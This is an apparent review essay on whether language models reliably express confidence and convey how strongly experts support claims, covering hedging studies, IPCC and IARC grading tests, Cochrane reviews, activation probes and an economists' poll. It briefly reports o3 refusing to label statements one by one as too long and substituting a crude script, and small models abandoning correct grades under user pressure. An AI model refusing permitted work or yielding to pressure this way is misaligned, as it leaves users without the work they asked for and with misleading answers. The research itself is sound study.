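In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether each model has its own consistent way of using phrases such as "I think" to mark its confidence. They told each model to use at most one such marker per sentence when uncertain. For every sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model check which of them contradicted it. If two of ten new answers contradict a sentence beginning "I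 think", the model's intrinsic confidence in that sentence is 80%. They averaged this confidence over all the "I think" sentences in a dataset to get the phrase's value for that model.

These values also predicted a model's confidence in new sentences better within a dataset than across datasets. The average error ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points within a dataset, depending on the model, and from 12 to 29 points across datasets. The values of different markers were close together, although the models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0% to 100%.

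When "no hedge" counted as a marker, Liu and Cohan's rankings were much more stable than the ones Liu and colleagues had found for accuracy, and most models had a correlation of at least 0.68 between datasets. But "no hedge" usually ranked near the top, and without it the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen3 model in the study. One small Qwen3 model was unaffected.

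For most models, whether they hedge is consistently related to their intrinsic confidence, but their choice of hedge is a much weaker sign of it. An evaluator could use the presence of a hedge to separate "certain" from everything else, but shouldn't read much into whether a model writes "probably" or "possibly".

Sampling measures confidence by how consistently a model gives an answer, but a model can repeat a common misconception very consistently.

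A passage's tone can also make it sound sure, even if it contains no markers. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) calls this quality assertiveness. The researchers trained automated raters to imitate people's assertiveness scores for 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and writing about science. They then compared the assertiveness of a model's explanations of political claims with its internal certainty about whether the claims were true. The raters' scores correlated strongly with how assertive other people found the explanations, but only weakly with the model's certainty. The explanations sounded assertive even when the model's certainty was low.

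One remedy is to train models to choose hedges according to their intrinsic confidence, using a lexicon of the probabilities people attach to each hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes these probabilities from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". If this training works, the words will match both the model's confidence and an average reader's understanding of them.

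### Do readers understand the words as intended?

People differ widely in the probability they attach to the same word, and an average doesn't show this. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. The subject also affects how people read a word. In one study that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

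Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 expressions of probability, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. Overall, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

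The researchers also tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and phrases. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching phrase, then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. If a model describes 80% as "likely" and then reads "likely" as 75%, it is off by 5 points. Most models were reasonably consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

A model may know what people mean by a phrase and still attach it to answers that don't warrant it. GPT-4o was one of the 19 models, yet Duan and colleagues valued its "very likely" at 36%. A vocabulary test can't detect this kind of error because it doesn't check whether the model's answers are right.

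People also misread phrases that experts have defined. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on 25 groups of lay readers in 24 countries. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range next to each term.

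In every group, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One sentence said that heat waves and other extremes would "very likely" continue to become more frequent. The IPCC defines "very likely" as at least 90%, but most readers took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

Printing the numerical range beside the term helped in every language. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of readers who saw the numbers gave an estimate that matched the IPCC's definition. Budescu told them that some readers may have let their own views about the climate influence their answers.

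The IPCC's numerical ranges for its probability terms may be part of the problem. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an attempt to replace them with ranges based on how Americans use the terms in daily life. When the researchers tested the new ranges on responses from Australia and the United Kingdom, about 40% of estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

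The heat-wave sentence now has four values:

| Reading of "very likely" | Confidence |
|---|---|
| IPCC definition | At least 90% |
| Human lexicon (Duan and colleagues) | 85% |
| Most lay readers of the IPCC's sentence | About 70% |
| GPT-4o's record on science questions (Duan and colleagues) | 36% |

Whether an evaluator should read a model's words by the experts' definitions or by how users understand them depends on the purpose. If the model is quoting the IPCC, "very likely" matches the experts' grade exactly. If the aim is to give the user the right degree of belief, the same words leave the user's estimate about 20 percentage points too low, and the model should add "at least a 90% chance".

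### "I am not sure" and "economists disagree"

A confidence number describes how sure someone is of an answer, but the answer to a contested question should report what experts think. "Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment" does this. "I am not sure whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment" describes only the speaker, and it would be true of someone who had never read any economics.

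Existing lexicons are poorly suited to distinguishing probable answers from contested ones. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses a list of sixteen expressions, which includes "I doubt" and "chances are about even" but nothing that reports disagreement. An evaluator who applied this list to "Economists disagree" would find no marker and might record the answer as unhedged and fully confident. Choosing the nearest phrase, "chances are about even", would be no better, because it would record a dispute as a probability of about 50%.

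Raters that read the whole sentence have a similar problem. Tao, Yeh and colleagues had people rate every expression on a single scale from 0 to 100, so a model trained on their ratings can record a dispute only as a point on that scale. It might reasonably give "Economists disagree" a score near 50. An assertiveness rater might give the same sentence 90, because it has no hedge. An evaluator couldn't tell from either score that the model had reported a division among experts.

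Readers sometimes see disagreement where the speaker only meant to give a probability. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents imagined a scientist at a round-table discussion who said a rise in temperature was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. Readers gave the two phrases similar average probabilities, 24% and 19%. But 48% of those who saw "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% of those who saw "a small possibility".

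A discussion may itself suggest disagreement, so the researchers also put the phrases in newspaper headlines and asked how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree. "Unlikely" again suggested less agreement. The effect was large for a forecast about temperature but small for one about rainfall. In another experiment, "10–33%" suggested more agreement than "unlikely", so giving the number can prevent some of the confusion. A model could also write "a small chance" to convey a low probability without implying a dispute.

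Models have trouble describing a forecast that is more than a single probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts, each a set of 100 probabilities clustered around a central value. The models had to describe the central value with one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms, and the spread with one of seven phrases from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". They usually gave the same description when shown the same forecast again, but their choices did not reliably follow the numbers, and they did much worse on the spread. Giving them the summary statistics didn't fix this.

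The test of spread was demanding because all the forecasts were fairly precise, with standard deviations of at most about 7 percentage points. A person might reasonably call all of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalised models that left some of the phrases unused. Spread within a forecast also differs from disagreement among experts, although both require a model to express more than one number.

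An evaluator could ask whose view a sentence describes before rating how strong it is. This would separate the model's own doubt from disagreement it reports among other people. In "I'm fairly sure that economists disagree about the minimum wage", "fairly sure" describes the model's confidence that economists disagree. A rater would misread the reply if it applied those words to a claim about how the minimum wage affects jobs.

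Liu and Cohan's sampling method could then check whether the model's confidence in its report is faithful. If the model states in all ten new answers that economists disagree, it is consistent about the state of the field. If it claims in five answers that the minimum wage reduces employment and denies it in the other five, it is inconsistent about the answer, and a user who sees only one reply won't learn of the dispute from it.

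None of the lexicons or raters described here separates how sure a model sounds from whether it reports that experts disagree, and the studies behind them did not test whether a rater could. Until someone tests this, an evaluator scoring replies to contested questions should have people label a sample by hand, recording the two separately.

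## Can models tell how strongly experts support a claim?

A model can convey an expert grade only if it can estimate what the grade is. To test this, researchers hide the grade that experts gave a claim and ask the model to supply it. Models do better than chance but not well without web search. They do well when they can search, but they may then be finding the published grade.

### Guessing the IPCC's label

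The main test of this kind uses CLIMATEX, the 2023 dataset of labelled IPCC sentences from Lacombe and colleagues. It contains 8,094 statements from three volumes of the sixth assessment. The researchers set aside 300 for testing and edited some of them by hand so they made sense without the surrounding paragraph.

The model receives a statement without its confidence label and chooses "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". For example, the IPCC assigned medium confidence to the statement that human influence contributed to the loss of oxygen in the upper ocean, so the model should answer "medium".

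In 2025 Lacombe and colleagues ran the test on newer models:

| Who or what chose the label | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the other 7,794 statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| A short script written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| Three people who were not climate experts | 36.2% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models without search, getting 146 of the 300 right. GPT-4 got 141 in 2023 with four labelled examples in its prompt, so models improved very little on this task in two years. These seem to be the latest published results on CLIMATEX, and models from 2026 may do better.

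Nobody knows what a good score would be. The researchers did not test climate scientists, and they suspect that even experts might do badly. A second team of IPCC authors wouldn't match every label, because IPCC authors have no formula for choosing labels.

RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, with 355 million parameters, yet it scored at least as well as Gemini. The gap between them was 15 statements, which could be luck in a test of 300. RoBERTa also had the big advantage of training on thousands of labeled IPCC sentences, so it could learn which topics and phrases go with which label without weighing any evidence about the climate.

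The script from o3 used wording alone to label the statements, and it beat the three human volunteers. The researchers gave o3 all 300 statements at once, and it refused to label them one by one because the job was too long. When they pressed it, it wrote a script that labelled a sentence "high" if it contained "very likely", "medium" if it contained "suggest" and "low" if it contained "unlikely".

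The first of those rules works because IPCC authors normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high, so "unlikely" should also have indicated "high".

A model might also have memorised some labels during training. In 2023 the researchers compared statements from the first volume, which came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended, with those from the two later ones. They measured how much a model's average answer rose with each step up in the true label, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers are unrelated to the labels. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.44 on the first volume and 0.19 on the later ones. The gap suggests memorisation, but the topics may also differ in difficulty, since the first volume covers physical science and the others cover the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared three years after the last volume and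 still missed half the labels, so it can't have memorised many of them.

### Do models overrate the evidence?

Lacombe and colleagues turned the labels into scores from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", then compared each model's average score with the experts'. Most models' averages were too high. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o averaged 0.28 points above the experts, Llama 3 70B 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.07.

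The researchers also stress that models overrate statements with low and medium confidence. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because "low" is the bottom label and any mistake on a "low" statement is therefore an overestimate. Someone who picked labels at random would overrate the "low" statements by a step and a half on average and underrate the "very high" ones by the same amount.

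GPT-4's results from 2023 fit this pattern. It overrated the "low" and "medium" statements, but its overall average was within a tenth of a step of the experts', so it must have underrated some of the others. Its main problem was that it could not tell the levels apart. The overall averages from 2025 are better evidence of a real bias towards certainty, at least for the models with large gaps.

Either way, a user who asks about a finding that the IPCC holds with low confidence will probably think it is better supported than it is.

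In 2023, models could answer "I don't know" but did so for at most 4% of prompts. The prompt described them as a knowledgeable climate assistant, which may have discouraged that answer. They declined more often when given nonsense sentences or stories from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, so they were at least responding to the content of the statements.

### Cancer agents, and the effect of longer reasoning

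To see whether the results held outside climate science, Lacombe and colleagues built a second test from IARC's list of 1,053 agents. The model must assign each agent to one of IARC's five groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 66.9% right without reasoning.

That is much better than its score on climate statements, but this test is easier to do well on without understanding. About half of the agents on an earlier copy of IARC's list were in Group 3, "not classifiable", so answering "Group 3" every time would score around 50%. IARC's list is also short and widely copied, so it is easier to memorise than thousands of IPCC sentences.

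The researchers used both tests to ask whether a model judges expert confidence better if it reasons for longer before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash lets the user set a budget for its reasoning, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). They varied the budget from zero to the maximum of 24,576:

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Correct on climate statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| Best result, between 64 and 192 | 45.0% |
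| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

On the IARC list, reasoning hurt straight away, and accuracy at the maximum budget was 62.2%. The model also became more confident. With no reasoning, its average confidence on climate statements was 6% above the experts', and with a budget of 384 tokens it was 21% above. On the IARC list the excess grew from 16% to 36% at 320 tokens. (Those last two figures deserve less weight, because Group 3 doesn't belong on a scale of confidence.)

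Lacombe and colleagues' results suggest that extra reasoning did not help much, and that moderate amounts may push a model towards overconfidence. As the reasoning budget grew, accuracy on climate statements rose by ten statements, fell to eighteen below the starting point, and then recovered, so that the largest budget did exactly as well as none. These figures all come from one model, and they don't support the paper's conclusion that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration.

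A confidence label records how well supported a group of authors judged a statement to be after reading the literature. If a model doesn't remember the studies they read, reasoning can't recover them, but it can produce plausible arguments for the statement, which might make it look better supported.

### Search: appraising evidence or finding the label?

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models understand scientific claims well enough and mostly lack access to the right evidence.

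A simpler explanation is that the models found the original sentences through search and copied the confidence labels. The IPCC's reports are free online and print each of these statements with its label at the end. The researchers do not report which pages the searches returned, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

The models seem much more likely to have copied the IPCC's ratings than to have assessed the evidence themselves. Independent assessments would often differ from the IPCC's by one level, so matching it nine times out of ten is implausibly good for independent judgment but about right for an imperfect search for the answer. Search also nearly closed the gap between the two Gemini models, as we would expect if they only had to find a sentence.

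Someone could easily check this by saving the pages the model opens, or by blocking the IPCC's reports and everything that quotes them. If accuracy stayed near 89% with those sources blocked, Lacombe and colleagues would be right.

Copying the label serves many users best. If someone asks how confident climate scientists are that human activity reduced oxygen in the ocean, a model that looks up the IPCC's grade will give a better answer than one that guesses. Most claims, however, have no panel grade to look up. A high score with search therefore does not show that a model can grade a new paper on ocean chemistry.

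*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two skills. The researchers took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report whose authors grade their findings in much the same way as the IPCC. For each claim, the report also summarizes the evidence, lists gaps in the research and explains the authors' confidence. The researchers gave 19 models the claim alone, then added these three passages one at a time. A model with only the first two passages has to work out the grade, but it can read the grade off the third, which describes the authors' confidence in the report's standard terms.

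When users asked neutrally, extra passages generally improved the models' accuracy. But Koneru and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether evidence helps a model to resist a user who is wrong. In one version, the user says that leading climate scientists prefer a different grade, and the researchers always chose one far from the right answer. Mistral-7B, a small open model, did as follows:

| What the model saw | Correct |
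|---|---|
| Claim only, neutral user | 52.9% |
| Claim only, user cites scientists | 4.3% |
| … plus the evidence | 38.1% |
| … plus the research gaps | 35.8% |
| … plus the authors' explanation of their confidence | 58.6% |

The evidence clearly improved the model's accuracy. Adding the passage that describes the authors' confidence raised accuracy by another 23 percentage points, but the model still gave the wrong grade for about four claims in ten. Including the gaps in the research slightly reduced accuracy, although a careful reader would use them to temper a grade.

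Different kinds of pressure affected different models. The appeal to scientists barely changed a Llama model's score, which fell from 31.8% to 28.3% when the model was given only the claim, but a sceptical "Are you sure?" cut it to 14.7%.

The neutral scores are less impressive than they look. In the report, 54% of the 770 claims are labelled "high confidence", so a model that always answered "high" would have beaten Mistral-7B's 52.9%. All 19 models are fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may resist pressure and use the evidence better.

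### Reaching the reviewers' conclusion from the same studies

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and judges what they show together. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave models the studies behind a review but not the review itself, so the models could not copy its conclusion from the prompt.

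The researchers wrote 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit whose volunteers review medical evidence. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model can also answer "insufficient data", meaning no study provided enough to analyse, or "uncertain effect", meaning the reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion. Models saw the full text of a study if it was freely available and the abstract if not. The researchers kept only questions for which these sources contained most of the data the reviewers had used.

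DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, with 62.4% correct, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. All 24 models missed 53 of the questions.

The models did best when one treatment was clearly better or worse and did worst on "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer and tended to confuse it with "no difference". One question was about pupils and staff who had been in contact with someone with Covid-19, and compared daily testing while still coming to school with isolating for ten days. The only study found similar rates of symptomatic infection, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because many test results for staff were missing and the estimate was imprecise. DeepSeek V3 had the full text but mentioned neither problem. It also relied on symptomatic infections when the question was about all infections.

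This mistake matters for calibration because the two answers would lead a user to very different conclusions. A head teacher told "no difference" would think that daily testing is as safe as isolation, but "uncertain effect" means that daily testing could be noticeably better or worse and the study could not show which.

Some of the confusion may come from the answer key, which records "no difference" if reviewers wrote "no significant difference". Reviewers can write "no significant difference" when a treatment has no effect, but also when the studies were too small to detect one. In the second case, "uncertain effect" would be a fair answer.

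Models also made the opposite mistake. In one review, the reviewers compared how often fluid-filled cysts formed after an operation with and without a drain left in place. They combined the studies' results statistically and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 identified two studies that seemed to conflict and answered "uncertain effect" without trying to combine their results. All 24 models again got the answer wrong.

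Polzak and colleagues argue that models lack scientific scepticism. They point out that models matched the reviewers more often when the reviewers rated the evidence as more certain, and when more of the individual studies agreed with the reviewers' conclusion. DeepSeek V3 got 92% right when every study agreed and 41% when none did.

That comparison is partly circular. To decide whether a study agreed with the reviewers, the researchers asked DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone and checked its answer against the key. So when every study "agreed", DeepSeek V3 had already answered correctly from each one separately and was likely to answer correctly from all of them together. The link with the certainty of the evidence avoids this circularity, but "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" are more common answers when evidence is weak, and models get those answers wrong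 more often anyway. The Covid question is better evidence for the charge, because the full text was available and the model ignored the flaws in it.

Telling the models to be sceptical didn't fix the problem. The researchers tried a prompt that asked the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer, describe each study's design and grade its evidence before answering. The prompt helped the weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's score fell by almost 20 percentage points. Extra training on medical texts never improved accuracy and usually lowered it. Reasoning models weren't consistently better either. DeepSeek V3 beat its reasoning counterpart, R1, but a Llama model trained on R1's outputs beat the ordinary Llama model.

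The benchmark can't show whether models distinguish certain from probable answers. If a review concludes that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the answer key records "lower", just as it does for a treatment that definitely reduces it.

### Grades read from a model's activations

A model may hold information that it doesn't state when asked. Tayebi Arasteh looked for evidence grades in 22 open-weight models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The 2026 study used 45,134 medical claims, of which 20,611 had their evidence graded as high, moderate, low or very low in strength.

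The method is a linear readout, which scores each grade for a claim using a weighted sum of the activations at the last token. Tayebi Arasteh fitted the weights on 14,425 graded claims and tested the readout on 3,093 others, without changing the models themselves.

The results are AUROC scores, on which guessing gives 50 and a perfect readout 100. For the grade "high", for example, the score is the chance that the readout ranks a random claim with that grade above a random claim without it. The median model's average score over the four grades was 71.8. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade, the median accuracy was 22.2%, slightly worse than picking one of the four grades at random. Six models gave no usable answers. Showing the models eight graded examples made no real difference.

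It is tempting to conclude that the models know how strong the evidence is and fail to say so. Tayebi Arasteh's own controls count against this. A simple classifier that only looks at which words and letter sequences a claim contains did better than the activations, and the readout lost most of its power when it had to work on unfamiliar material:

| What the grade was predicted from | AUROC |
|---|---|
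| Words in the claim | 78.9 |
| Activations | 71.8 |
| Activations, comparing claims from one source only | 59.9 |
| Activations, on medical topics left out of training | 58.0 |
| Activations, on a grading system left out of training | 52.0 |

Adding the activations to the word classifier did not improve it for any of the 22 models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the best readout, which would be surprising if the readout measured an understanding of medicine. Scores for new topics also varied widely, from 38.7 for excessive drinking to 100 for cardiovascular disease. Scores as high as 100 occurred where a topic's claims all came from one source, so the readout could identify the source.

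#### What the grades in this study measure

The four sources write in different styles and supply different grades, so knowing a claim's source makes its grade much easier to guess. A bigger problem is that most of the grades did not come from experts. Of the 20,611 claims, 19,870 are findings of single trials from Trialstreamer, an automated database of trial reports. Software estimates the risk that each trial is biased. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this estimate and called the best quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low".

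One claim in the style of that source is that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones, and its grade is "very low". A reader can't tell from that sentence how well the trial was run, let alone which quarter of a ranking it fell into. A well-informed doctor would also guess badly. So we can't infer much from the models' inaccurate stated grades about whether they could recognise strong evidence.

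The comparison is also lopsided, because the readout had learned from thousands of graded claims and the models had seen at most eight. The readout's accuracy was 47%, which looks far better than the models' 22%. But almost half of the test claims are "low", and always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%. (AUROC isn't inflated in this way, so the readout did pick up some real differences between claims.)

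Most of the "high" grades come from a list of medical reversals, which are practices that doctors had accepted until a trial showed they didn't work. Tayebi Arasteh labels each as false but strongly supported, because it was once well supported. These labels don't always fit the text of the claim. One example describes a trial in Sri Lanka in which lockable boxes for pesticides did not reduce poisonings, and calls this a reversal. The text accurately describes the trial, which covered more than 50,000 households, yet the dataset marks it false. These claims are also about 130 words long, compared with 22 for the Trialstreamer claims, so a classifier can easily identify them.

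The US Preventive Services Task Force supplied only 122 claims, but it is the only source with all four grades. One problem with converting its letters to a scale of evidence is that C becomes "low", although a C requires at least moderate certainty. Another is that D and I both become "very low". Screening for genital herpes has a D, so a model that answered "the evidence against this is fairly strong" would be right about the evidence but marked wrong under the dataset's labels.

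This also makes it hard to interpret the readout's failure to carry over between grading systems. Tayebi Arasteh treats that failure as a sign that the readout never captured evidence strength in general. But if one system ranks single trials by their risk of bias and another rates the net benefit of screening, even a perfect measure of evidence strength would match neither very well.

The last control tested whether the readout was detecting truth instead of evidence. Tayebi Arasteh built a set of claims in which true and false ones were equally common at each grade, and found that the direction in the activations that tracked grade predicted truth about as well as chance (AUROC 50.4). But nearly all the "low" claims in this set were one-sentence trial results, and the "high" ones were mostly recommendations and reversals. The readout separated the two grades almost perfectly (99.9), probably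 because they are written so differently. The test therefore shows only that a claim's style does not predict its truth, which was already expected.

Tayebi Arasteh suggests that developers could still use the readout to flag weakly supported claims for a doctor to check, which it does with an AUROC of 69.2. A simple text classifier does about as well without access to the model's activations. Neither would help a doctor much, because a "weak" claim in this dataset usually comes from a trial that software ranked outside the top quarter.

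A fairer test would use claims written in the same style and graded by experts on the strength of the evidence. Polzak and colleagues' benchmark could supply some. It records how certain the Cochrane reviewers were about each conclusion, when they stated it, along with the studies they read. Researchers could ask a model for that rating with and without the studies, without letting it look up the review.

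## Do models commit on settled questions and report division on contested ones?

A model that can identify how strongly experts support a claim should also answer accordingly, committing when they treat the matter as settled and describing the disagreement when they are divided. Models lower their stated confidence when experts disagree, some much more than others. It is less clear whether they would describe the disagreement to users, because most tests make them pick one answer.

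### Fifteen models take the economists' poll

Gürdal and Torul gave 15 models the 885 statements that the Clark Center had put to its panels of economists. They used one older and two newer models from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. In the prompt, they told each model that it was an expert academic economist and required it to choose one of the poll's five answers, explain its choice in a sentence or two and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

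The table compares the models' answers with the 45,983 responses from economists. The middle column leaves out economists who gave no opinion, an option the models didn't have.

| Answer | All economists | Economists with an opinion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
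| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | – | – |

The models almost never strongly agreed with anything, so they usually answered "agree" both to settled questions and to ones where economists only lean towards an answer. These answers were more cautious than the economists', yet the models reported higher confidence, averaging 7.47 out of 10 compared with 5.78 for the economists. A reader's impression of how sure a model is would therefore depend on whether they looked at its answer or its confidence score.

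Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models' reasoning expressed stronger opinions than their votes. For each statement, they had Claude write a short justification for each of the five possible votes, then measured which one a model's own explanation most resembled. This method put 22.3% of the weight on "strongly agree". They conclude that training models to sound neutral suppresses the conviction in their reasoning.

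That is a lot to infer from a comparison of wording. People who agree and people who strongly agree give much the same reasons, so the method may split the weight between the two more or less at random. The votes it implies also match the economists' most common vote at most 38.3% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the models' actual votes.

On average, the models chose "uncertain" half as often as economists who gave an opinion. This is surprising, because a model that would have preferred to give no opinion could express that only by choosing "uncertain". The rate varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "uncertain" for 32.9% of the statements, more often than the economists did, and GPT-5.2 for 19.9%. Grok 4.1 chose it for 0.7%, or about six of the 885 statements.

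### What happens when the economists disagree

Gürdal and Torul scored each model by how often it gave the economists' most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best at 64.6% and Grok 4.1 did worst at 45.2%. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, matched the most common answer on 58.9% of the statements but was within one step of it on 96.6%.

The models did slightly worse on more recent statements. On average, their answers were 0.007 of a step further from the most common vote with each later year of publication, or about a tenth of a step between 2011 and 2025. This trend was only marginally significant.

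Models may make more errors on recent statements because they know less about recent events, or because recent questions are more contested. Gürdal and Torul tested this with a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters when the others are held constant. When they accounted for the spread of the economists' votes and the share who chose "uncertain", the yearly increase in error fell by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Both measures strongly predicted error. Recent statements were therefore not noticeably harder for the models than older ones on which economists were just as divided and uncertain.

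Gürdal and Torul conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training data and fail without one. That may be true, but the scoring accounts for part of the failure. Suppose 40% of economists agree with a statement, 35% disagree and 25% are uncertain. The correct answer is then scored as "agree", and a model that answers "disagree" is two steps off, although more than a third of the experts gave the same answer. Economists would do badly on this test too. Two economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time on the least contested third of the statements, and 31.2% of the time on the most contested third.

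The researchers also checked whether a model's error changed suddenly at the date its training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.21 of a step on statements published after that date, which suggests that it had been recalling earlier debates. Claude 3 Haiku's error didn't change significantly. Both models are old and their results differ, so they are weak evidence about current models.

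#### Confidence on contested questions

A model that has to pick a side can still report low confidence in its choice. Among the newest models from each developer, confidence fell as the economists' votes became more spread out, but the size of the fall varied a lot. Gürdal and Torul's estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence would be 2.5 points out of 10 lower when the panel splits evenly between "agree" and "disagree" than when it is unanimous, while Grok 4.1's would be only 0.7 points lower.

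High confidence on a contested question is not always a mistake. The prompt didn't say what "confidence" referred to, so a model might answer "uncertain" with a confidence of 9 because it is sure that the question is open, which would be an excellent answer. This doesn't explain Grok 4.1's high confidence, because it took a side on almost every statement, with an average confidence of 8.4.

The same vagueness undermines the study's figures for calibration error, which treat a confidence of 7 out of 10 as a 70% chance of matching the most common vote. GPT-5.2 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.061, compared with 0.218 for the economists, and 13 of the 15 models have a lower error than the economists. But nobody asked the economists to predict how their colleagues would vote, so an economist who confidently dissents for good reasons looks badly calibrated. Economists who gave the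 highest confidence ratings matched the majority less often than those who gave moderate ones.

On the most contested third of statements, Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still matched the economists noticeably more often when they were more confident. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, confidence on those statements was almost unrelated to whether they matched.

Asking several models doesn't reveal a dispute either. On the most contested third of statements, two models gave the same answer 61.0% of the time, about twice as often as two economists did. The models agreed more partly because they use fewer of the five options, but their votes were also more strongly correlated across all the statements (0.65, compared with 0.37 for the economists). Choosing models from different developers made almost no difference. A user who asks three chatbots about a disputed policy may well get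 the same answer from all three and conclude that economists agree.

Gürdal and Torul's study is also limited because it used a single prompt and left extended reasoning off for every model except two from DeepSeek that always use it. They also asked each model to answer as one economist, and individual economists take sides. A model that picks a side in that role might describe the dispute if asked what economists think.

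### Asking for the experts' view or the model's own

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether models respond differently to those two requests. They compiled 104 questions, some from existing collections and some of their own, ranging from chemistry facts to policy disputes and matters of taste. They put each question to eight models in five ways:

- a neutral request for the model's "take"
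- a request for what mainstream experts generally hold
- a request for the model's personal position
- a request to map out the range of opinions
- a claim by the user that the answer is fairly clear-cut, with a request to agree or disagree.

Two other models then labelled each sentence of the replies as reporting facts or other people's views, stating the replying model's own position, or doing neither. Liu and Ren excluded the sentences that did neither and measured the share of the rest that stated the model's own position. A reply with six sentences of reporting and two of opinion would score 25%.

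All eight models gave more of their own opinions when asked for them. Compared with the request for expert opinion, the share rose by 55 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' own views almost disappeared when users asked what experts think or asked for the range of opinions. So a user who wants to know whether a question is contested can get a better answer by asking what experts think instead of asking the question directly.

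Most people don't phrase questions that way, and the neutral request shows what they are likely to get. For most models, between about 27% and 48% of the relevant sentences stated the model's own position, yet the replies hardly ever contained phrases such as "I think". A reader may not be able to tell whether "A higher minimum wage costs some workers their jobs" is a finding that economists accept or the model's side of an argument. If the claim is contested, stating it without attribution makes it look settled.

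Models also gave opinions when a user said the answer was clear-cut and asked whether they agreed. This produced almost as many opinions as asking directly for the model's position, and for several models it produced more.

The direction of those opinions wasn't very stable. Liu and Ren had a model classify each reply's overall stance as positive, negative, neutral or absent, then compared the stances across the three kinds of prompt that allow an opinion. Agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.49 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Some of the disagreement probably comes from models moving between "neutral" and a mild opinion, which is less worrying than reversing their position.

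This test doesn't show whether models commit on settled questions and report division on contested ones, though its questions include 24 checkable facts and 15 claims that look settled but are in dispute. Liu and Ren don't report results for each type, and they call this the most obvious missing analysis. A small change in opinion could mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro sensibly refuses to have personal views about chemistry, or that it avoids taking a position on anything.

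Liu and Ren also didn't check whether the models' descriptions of expert opinion were correct. The answer "economists agree that minimum wages destroy jobs" would count as reporting other people's views, as prompted, even if economists don't agree. Nobody compared the labels with human judgements.
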